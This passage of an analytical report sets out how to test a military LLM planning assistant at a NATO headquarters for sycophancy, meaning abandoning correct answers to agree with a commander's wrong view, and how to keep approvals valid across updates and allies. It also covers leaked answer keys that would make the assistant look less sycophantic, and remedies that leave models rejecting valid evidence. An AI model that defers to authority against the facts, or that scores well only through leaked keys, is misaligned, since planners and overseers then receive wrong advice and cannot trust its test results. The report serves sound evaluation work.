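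They also need a version that mentions the wrong answer without attributing it to anyone, such as "The staff discussed whether the port could unload a brigade in three days." *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* includes this kind of control. If the assistant changes its answer just as often with this version, the commander's authority is probably not the cause.

### Testing the staff as well

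Wrong advice does little harm if somebody catches it. In the test of the second claim, planners receive a sample of the assistant's answers in the time they would normally have, and observers count the errors the planners catch. The share of cases in which wrong advice reaches the commander is the assistant's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that staff miss.

| Situation | Assistant wrong | Errors staff catch | Wrong advice reaching the commander |
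|---|---|---|---|
| No stated view | 15% | 40% | 9% |
| Commander's wrong view, same checking | 27% | 40% | 16.2% |
| Commander's wrong view, weaker checking | 27% | 20% | 21.6% |

The last row assumes that planners are less willing to question advice that agrees with the commander, and catch only 20 per cent of the errors in it. An assurer who measured the staff's catch rate on neutral cases and applied it to all cases would report 16.2 per cent, and so understate the true figure by a quarter.

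The 21.6 per cent figure is slightly pessimistic because it counts all 108 wrong answers as agreeing with the commander. If only the 60 that flipped agreed, and staff caught 40 per cent of the other 48, the figure would be 19.2 per cent.

A trial needs about 80 errors of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 40 per cent catch rate from a 20 per cent one. This figure comes from the standard formula, which *evalci* (2026) includes in a software package for evaluators. The trial needs more errors if each planner checks several drafts, because a careless planner may miss the errors in all of them.

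The observers should also count how often planners reject correct advice, because a planner who rejects everything would catch every error. West Point cadets rejected correct AI advice far more often than they followed wrong advice.

Fixing the assistant is safer than telling planners to try harder. To get back to 9 per cent, planners would have to catch two-thirds of the errors, more than three times as many as in the weaker case. Dstl warns against relying on superhuman efforts from users, and tired planners may not manage even two-thirds.

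### Proving that a serious error is rare

Some errors are too serious to average with the rest. For example, if the commander has said that a building is empty, the assistant must not leave out a report of families inside. Brunssum wants 95 per cent confidence that the assistant omits such a report in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

If the true failure rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of passing one trial would be 0.99, and the chance of passing *n* independent trials would be 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The testers need that chance to be no more than 5 per cent:

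0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 trials without a failure. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a shortcut that drug safety researchers use, called the rule of three. If no events occur in *n* cases, the upper limit on the event rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 1 per cent for 300 cases.

If the testers allow one failure, they need 473 trials. They must choose the number in advance, because a team that adds trials after each failure until the result looks acceptable no longer has 95 per cent confidence.

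Good assistants can also fail the test. An assistant that fails once in 200 cases, half the permitted rate, has just a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A supplier whose product is only slightly better than required should ask for a longer test that allows a few failures.

The trials have to be independent, so 299 rewordings of one report about one building would not be enough. The testers must also be able to recognise a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who have seen no harmful events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If Brunssum's markers notice only 80 per cent of omissions, 299 trials with no recorded failures support a limit of 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

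### Questions with no agreed answer

Many of a commander's most important decisions, such as whether to make the main effort in the north or the south, have no agreed answer. Testers can still measure how much the commander's stated preference changes the assistant's advice. They ask 100 such questions neutrally, then with the commander favouring the north, then with the commander favouring the south. If the assistant recommends the north 50, 70 and 35 times respectively, its recommendations for the north differ by 35 percentage points depending on which option the commander favours.

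Some of that shift may be reasonable, because a commander who prefers the north may be willing to accept a risk there, but the assistant should still report the risk. Officers who do not know which version they are reading could list the serious objections in each answer, and the testers could count how many are missing when the commander likes the plan.

This part of the test may produce the worst results. Huang and Zhang found that a mildly worded opposing opinion moved a model about 40 points more on moral questions where its own answers were divided than on questions it always answered the same way. Results from the 400 questions with agreed answers could therefore understate sycophancy where the commander most needs independent advice.

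### Keeping the answers secret

Dstl recommends that an independent team test the most critical algorithms with independent data. Leaked questions would raise the Brunssum assistant's neutral score, making it look more knowledgeable than it is. They could also lower its flip rate, making it look less sycophantic than it is, because models tend to change high-confidence answers less often.

Answers can also leak through a headquarters' classified network. If someone saves the answer key there, an assistant that searches the network's documents may find it. The testers should keep the key elsewhere and write some new questions for every test, with different ports, dates and tonnages. If the assistant does much better on the old questions than on equally hard new ones, they should discard the old ones.

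### Choosing the threshold

Dstl says the question of how much assurance is enough remains unanswered. Brunssum can at least work backwards from the harm it will accept. Suppose the commander will tolerate undetected wrong advice in 5 per cent of cases and planners catch 20 per cent of errors. The assistant may then be wrong in at most 6.25 per cent of cases (0.05 ÷ 0.8). This assistant exceeds that limit even when the planner states no view, because it gets 15 per cent of those questions wrong.

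The commander might reasonably object that the staff were never that accurate without the software. Testers can check this by giving the same questions to planners without the assistant, with and without the commander's wrong view. If unaided planners bring the commander wrong advice in 25 per cent of those cases, 21.6 per cent would be an improvement, and a limit of 5 per cent would keep a useful tool out of service.

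The testers should compare the limit with the unfavourable end of the interval. If Brunssum allows a loss of 15 points, a measured loss of 12 does not establish that the assistant passes, because the interval reaches 16. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many questions, or 1,600. The person accountable for the risk should set the limit before seeing any results, since almost any team that has just measured a loss of 12 points will find a limit of 15 reasonable.

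### What the remedies cost

A remedy can reduce sycophancy by making the assistant reject corrections in general, including valid ones. The testers therefore need cases in which the assistant starts out wrong and the commander is right, or has a new report that proves the point. They can start with the 60 questions the assistant got wrong when asked neutrally, but they should add more hard questions because an acceptance rate of 50 per cent on 60 questions has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

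Shapira and colleagues found this trade-off in recent models. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted only 27 per cent of suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet, even though half of the suggestions were correct. If a headquarters bought Opus for its low sycophancy, the model might also reject a valid engineering survey.

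| Remedy | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model turns the user's view into a neutral question | Largest reduction in sycophancy that Dubois and colleagues measured | May change the meaning; untested on questions with a known answer |
| Instruction not to defer to the user | Reduces deference | Models also follow reliable sources less |
| Required counter-argument | Little or no gain in Hussain and Nielbo's closest test | More to read, and correct advice from others loses some influence |
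| Working through the problem before answering | Helps on questions the model can work out | Slower; no clear gain on questions of recall |
| Training the model not to yield | Often large reductions in small open models | Often damages its response to real evidence |

Neutral prompting is probably the best remedy to try first. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewording could subtly alter what a user means, a particular risk with a commander's guidance, which mixes beliefs with decisions. A belief such as "The port can take a brigade" should be reworded as a question, but "The main effort will be in the north" may be an order, and the staff will not want an assistant that keeps questioning it. Planners would have to mark which sentences are open to challenge.

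The evidence that requiring a counter-argument reduces sycophancy is weak. Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 open models by showing them other AI models that agreed on a wrong answer. Adding a "devil's advocate" that offered a different wrong answer raised the share of correct answers the models kept by 1.5 points, too little to distinguish from zero, and lowered the share of correct suggestions they accepted by 3.7 points. A single dissenter that gave the correct answer helped much more. At Brunssum, a counter-argument based on the port survey might therefore be useful, but one the assistant invents to meet a quota probably would not.

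Asking the models to reason first was the only remedy that improved both measures, and it did so only in subjects such as mathematics and physics. In those subjects, the share of correct answers the models kept rose by 7.2 points, and the share of correct suggestions they accepted rose by 9.6 points. A planner could reasonably expect a similar benefit for questions about fuel consumption or bridge loads, but not for questions about the enemy's intentions. Hussain and Nielbo expect looking up a document to work even better, but they have not tested it.

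Retraining has the most worrying side effects. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained one small model to resist pressure. On a fact-checking test, it yielded to unsupported objections 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 percentage points less often when given real evidence. Training for both resistance to pressure and responsiveness to evidence reduced this damage but did not always remove it.

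Staff procedures could help too. TechTarget's *AI sycophancy*, a guide for business leaders, recommends recording initial views before anyone uses the AI, building the opposing case in a separate session and naming a person to challenge the premise. The advice is sensible but untested, and following it takes time that a headquarters may not have. Brunssum could try these procedures in half of its team trials and compare the catch rates.

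### Matching results to requirements

The last step is to link each result to the requirement it supports. The codes are those of the European Defence Agency.

| Result | Requirement | Conclusion from the illustrative figures |
|---|---|---|
| 12-point loss, flip rate of 17.6% | NATO's reliability principle; JSP 936 performance targets; reliability (TAID-22) and robustness (TAID-28) | Fails a limit of 5 points, since even the favourable end of the interval is 8 |
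| 5% of correct answers turn wrong in a neutral repeat | Repeatability (TAID-23) | Acceptable only if the contract allows it |
| Staff catch 20–40% of errors | NATO's "appropriate human-machine interaction" (TAID-15); JSP 936 human-factors criteria | Too low to make up for the assistant's errors |
| 299 trials without a serious failure | JSP 936's demand for confidence proportionate to risk | Still to run |
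| Correct views and new evidence change the answer | JSP 936's duty to examine reasonable failure modes | Still to run |

Given these figures, an assurer should not sign the top claim. The person who accepts the risk could still approve a narrower use, in which planners put neutral questions to the assistant before the commander issues guidance and check every answer against its source. The approval should state that the assistant scored 12 points lower when given the commander's view, so that nobody later pastes the guidance into a prompt and assumes the tests covered that use.

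## Keeping an approval valid after model updates and across allies

Any approval at Brunssum would cover one version of the imaginary assistant, used in one way. Within a month, the supplier might offer a newer model, an engineer might rewrite the hidden instructions sent with every question, and a captain might build an application that turns the summaries into a threat map. The assistant would have the same name and look the same, but the test results might no longer apply to it.

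Repeating the whole approval after every model update would take too long. NATO's Maven platform needed six months for initial security accreditation and a year for full approval, according to CSET's *Coalition Operations*, published in September 2026. That was quick compared with American networks, where accreditation can take 18 months, but developers release new language models much more often. An assurer therefore needs a short test for routine changes and a rule for when to repeat the full approval.

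### Which changes should trigger a new test

Existing texts require testing throughout a system's life but give little guidance on how to meet this requirement. Even Britain's more specific JSP 936 ties a new ethical risk assessment to how much the assistant's scope or outputs have changed, and a team cannot know how a new model has changed the outputs without testing it. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends a continuous certification cycle for units that use decision-support systems, which is closer to what Brunssum needs.

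A sensible rule is to run a short test after any change to the assistant's inputs, how it produces answers or who uses it.

| Change | What could go wrong | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | Almost anything, including more sycophancy | All questions, with and without the commander's view, and the serious-error trials |
| Hidden instructions | The assistant defers more, or drops its warnings | A sample of questions, with and without the commander's view |
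| Data source added or removed | An outdated survey displaces the current one | Questions that depend on that source, plus a sample of the others |
| Access rule or data tag | Some users' answers lose a report | The same questions from accounts with different access |
| User-built application | Staff use the output for something nobody tested | A definition of the new use, then a test of it |
| New group of users | Staff catch fewer errors | A trial with those users |

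Maven has about 50 user-built applications and accepts several models, and SIGNAL Media reports that it also includes tools from French, German, Finnish and British companies. With four models, the 50 applications would make 200 pairs, and nobody will test them all properly. The headquarters could instead approve each application with one named model and block all other pairs.

Testers should compare the old and new versions question by question. Suppose the new model answers 352 of the 400 neutral questions correctly, up from 340, because 32 answers became right and 20 became wrong. This gain is too small to support a supplier's claim of improvement, since the McNemar statistic is (32 − 20)² ÷ 52, or about 2.8, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance. The 20 new errors are also on questions where planners have learned to trust the assistant. If the new model abandons 88 of its 352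 correct answers when the commander states a wrong view, the flip rate has risen from 17.6 to 25 per cent.

NATO controls Maven's updates, so nobody should be able to change its models without NATO's knowledge. A headquarters that reaches a model through a supplier's cloud has less protection, but it could check for unannounced changes by asking the assistant the same 50 questions every night. In the neutral repeat at Brunssum, 34 of 400 answers changed between right and wrong by chance, so about four of the 50 would change even if the model stayed the same. If 12 changed, the headquarters should ask the supplier whether the model had been updated.

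### What to record while the system is in use

Besides the log of questions and answers needed for traceability, the headquarters should keep the hidden instructions behind each answer. It should also record whether the officer accepted, edited or overruled the advice, with a one-line reason, and add the outcome if it later becomes known.

Outcomes provide limited evidence about the quality of the assistant's advice. If a commander rejects its route, nobody finds out whether the convoy would have arrived, so the record mostly contains outcomes for advice that staff followed. To avoid this problem, an officer who is not working on the current plan could compare 20 randomly chosen summaries with the original reports each week. The officer needs to be free of the planning deadline because, as *AI Decision Support Systems* by the American think tank IAPS points out, recommendations are difficult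 to verify independently under time pressure. IAPS also expects effective human oversight to narrow as the systems become more capable.

An audit of 20 summaries a week is manageable but not very sensitive to changes in the omission rate. If the assistant normally omits something critical from 5 per cent of summaries, the officer will find about four faulty summaries among the 80 audited over four weeks. An alarm set at eight faulty summaries would go off by chance in about one four-week period in 20. If the omission rate doubled to 10 per cent, the alarm would go off in only 55 per cent of four-week periods. The audit should therefore only supplement retesting.

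The audit is most useful alongside the overrule rate, because neither figure means much by itself.

| Staff overrule the assistant | Errors found by the audit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Less often | Fewer | The assistant has improved |
| Less often | As many as before | Staff are checking less |
| As often as before | More | The assistant has got worse and staff have not noticed |
| More often | As many as before | Staff are catching more errors, or rejecting good advice |

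The second row shows the clearest sign of growing reliance. Other signs are that officers approve drafts of the same length in less time, open fewer sources, or can't finish a plan when the system goes down. The headquarters should use these figures to assess whole staff sections rather than individual officers, who would soon learn to open every source without reading it.

### Reporting incidents and withdrawing the system

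BABL AI's *AI in Combat*, a summary of CSET's earlier report, lists two further recommendations: responsible AI officers in military units, who would oversee incident reporting, and a record of incidents and harms. The A Coruña text also calls for a reporting procedure. At Brunssum, the record should include near misses. A planner who catches a wrong port capacity before the briefing prevents harm, but the next planner may miss it. A two-line report would be enough to start a retest.

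The British and NATO rules on halting a system work only if somebody recognises the harm, so the approval should specify in advance which errors trigger suspension or further testing. For example, the assistant could be suspended from all strike planning if it omits one report of civilians near a target, and eight omissions in the four-week audit could trigger the long test.

It should be easier to stop the assistant than to restart it. The duty officer needs the authority to suspend it at any hour without first consulting a general, while only the person who accepted the risk should be able to restore it. The approval should assign these powers to posts rather than to named individuals, because people change jobs. According to SIGNAL Media, for example, Colonel David of Task Force Maven plans to retire in early 2027, and his team will double in size within months.

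Where possible, a headquarters should also withdraw approval only from the part of the system that failed. Switching off all of Maven because one application misreads tonnages would also take away the staff's picture of the battlefield. If the headquarters keeps the last approved version installed, it can return to it within minutes.

After staff stop a faulty assistant, they still have to deal with the advice it has already given. If an update on 3 March makes it misread tables and a logistics officer notices on 24 March, the staff have to find three weeks of drafts, including any that other headquarters copied into their own plans. They can find these quickly if each draft carries the model version. They must then warn the allies who received the drafts.

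### When allies restrict what they share

CSET examined four uses of decision-support systems in coalitions: building a common picture of the battlefield, supporting targeting decisions, deciding which information can go to which ally, and translating between languages. It found advantages in all four. For example, coalition staffs now track national caveats in "enormous spreadsheets", and software could keep them in one place. CSET considers the main obstacles political or bureaucratic, including limits on sharing information and a lack of trust in coalition partners and in the technology.

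In November 2026 Admiral Vandier of Allied Command Transformation made a similar complaint, telling the publication Rapporteur that outdated security policies limit allies' ability to share classified information, which hinders NATO's use of AI. This account comes from *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet with an interest in publicising NATO's difficulties.

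The complaint is credible, though, because Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, had described a related problem in May. Commercial intelligence such as satellite images has to reach commanders across 32 national classification systems, but it enters NATO "mostly through exceptions and workarounds, not designed pathways", he said in Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026). Lynch wants new data-use policies, classification guides, contract frameworks and rules on what nations can release, according to Defense News' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026).

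Because of these restrictions, testers should repeat a sample of questions from accounts that match each nation's access. A warning that the assistant had withheld something would help planners, but even the existence of a report can be secret, so the nation that supplied it would have to agree to the warning.

Better sharing would also require retesting, because it changes the data. La Lettre's *Les plans de Pierre Vandier pour le cloud de combat de l'Otan* (2026) reports that Vandier presented a combat cloud to the 32 allies on 25 November and that the cloud is due to be operational in 2027. If it gives the Brunssum assistant thousands of new reports a day, earlier test results will be weak evidence of how well the assistant finds the important ones.

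### Whose threshold applies

Allies that use the same software may still have different rules for using it. A state that reads Article 36 broadly may have to complete a legal review before its officers use a tool that nominates targets, while another state's officers in the same headquarters are already using it. Finabel's *One more challenge to EU unity?* observes that interoperability frameworks cover data protection, connections and communication, but not whether the systems' decisions are aligned. Two national systems could exchange data without error and still recommend different routes for a convoy because one ranks routes by speed and the other by risk.

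Oktenli (2026) argues in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that NATO's principles do not settle which state's threshold for permitting lethal action prevails in autonomous strikes. The paper proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form, and that the shared system apply the strictest one and log which it used. Allies would also rehearse their disagreements in exercises.

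The proposal adapts fairly well to error limits for advice. Suppose three allies at Brunssum will let a system omit a critical report in at most 5, 2 and 1 per cent of cases respectively. To be 95 per cent confident that it meets their limits, they would need 59, 149 and 299 trials without a failure. A single test of 299 trials without a failure would satisfy all three, with modest extra effort.

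The drawback is that the strictest ally gets a veto. If one government demanded a limit of 0.1 per cent, the test would need almost 3,000 trials, and a useful assistant might fail it. That government could instead forbid only its own officers to use the assistant, but its brigade might still receive orders that other officers had drafted with the assistant's help. The headquarters should therefore mark such drafts and let every contributing state see the test results.

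### Accepting another country's test results

None of the declarations obliges an ally to hand over its results or to accept anyone else's. NATO's revised AI strategy offers the alliance as a platform for sharing information and good practice, which falls well short of mutual recognition. CSET's *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, an older study, suggests that the Pentagon use its existing science and technology agreements with allies, rather than negotiate new ones, for purposes that include testing and evaluation. This is practical because an agreement that already covers secret research may also cover test reports.

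Britain's JSP 936, for example, requires a senior officer or delegate to be satisfied that AI developed abroad meets UK policy, so foreign evidence can count if it is good enough. Before relying on a German test of the Brunssum assistant, a British assurer should check that the Germans tested the same model version, hidden instructions, data sources and uses. If these match, the results would be a fair guide to how often the assistant is wrong, but a much poorer guide to how often British planners catch its errors. German officers may read English drafts more slowly and carefully than native speakers, or miss a nuance that a native speaker would notice. Britain should therefore repeat the staff trial even if it accepts the rest of the German evidence.

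A small independent check would make acceptance safer. Suppose the German report gives 73 per cent accuracy on 400 questions that include the commander's wrong view. The British write 100 new questions of the same kind, and the assistant gets 60 right. Chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 10 points, so the questions, the configuration or the marking probably differed. The two teams should find out which before Britain signs. If the gap were only 3 points, Britain could accept the German result without repeating most of the work.

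The Germans could keep their questions secret by giving the British only their method, marking rules and results, and letting a British officer inspect the questions in Germany.

### Owning the data and testing the model

Derk Boswijk, the Dutch state secretary for defence, told the House of Representatives in June 2026 that a "fully fledged alternative" to Palantir must be available within two years, according to Euronews (2026). SIGNAL Media attributed this deadline to the House, but it was the government's. Some members wanted to go further. Dassen (2026), in *Motie van het lid Dassen*, noted that the Dutch forces also use Palantir through NATO's Maven, and asked the government to end all use within two years. Boswijk advised the House against the motion. He promised to phase out the software as soon as possible, but called this an "uphill battle" because several NATO countries now use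 the software, according to the debate record, Tweede Kamer's *Materieel*.

The government has a plan with two tracks, set out in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026). On the first track, it expects the core of a European system to be operational by mid-2028, and it is discussing joint development with Germany, France, Britain and Norway. On the second, it keeps using Palantir under three safeguards:

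- Only Palantir employees with Dutch nationality and security clearance can access the network.
- All data stay under Dutch control in a private cloud.
- Palantir's staff take no part in operations or exercises and can see only metadata, such as usage statistics.

These are sensible protections against spying and outside interference, but none of them requires anyone to test the advice. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's briefing note *Tweesporenbeleid ‘AI-Decision Support Systems’* says such systems make decisions faster and more accurate. Neither document cites a test that supports this.

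David argued that NATO owns its data and controls every update. He was not answering the Dutch parliament, but his argument is the closest thing to a reply from the alliance. Vandier made a similar argument in May. According to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*, he considered greater control over data, intellectual property and information sharing a more realistic short-term goal for Europe than complete technological independence.

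Owning the data lets NATO decide who sees a report, and controlling updates lets it refuse a new version, but neither measures how often the current version is wrong. Critics in several countries want to be able to inspect the software. Six Dijkstra (2025), in *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s*, objected that Dutch regulators have no access to Palantir's source code, and Koschyk and Joslyn (2026), in *Europe's answer to Palantir?*, report a German expert's criticism of the software's "black box" design.

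With access to the code, an inspector could check how the platform applies a data tag or which documents it passes to the language model. But no one can tell how sycophantic a model is by reading the platform's source code, or even the numbers that make up the model. Testers have to measure it, so they need the right to run the exact version in service as often as they like, with their own questions, and to see its hidden instructions. The contract should also let them show the results to allies.

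Dependence on a supplier can still disrupt an approval. CSET reports that recent US government actions against the AI company Anthropic have made allies more worried about the reliability of American suppliers. If a headquarters lost access to a model at short notice, it would have to use a replacement that nobody had tested for the headquarters' work. It could reduce that risk by testing a second model in advance, preferably from a different company and country.

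The old approval would not carry over to a European platform either. France and Germany have pledged to build a rival to Palantir's military software, according to The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*, and France already has Arcadia in development. RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025) found little consensus across NATO on what makes a cloud "sovereign", which delays purchases and complicates interoperability.

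The Netherlands plans to set up a unit that will later introduce and test the European system. It would be better to start testing now, while Palantir's software is still in use. If the ministry measures how often Dutch planners receive wrong advice today and how often they catch it, it can ask the new system the same kinds of question in 2028 and see whether the advice has improved.
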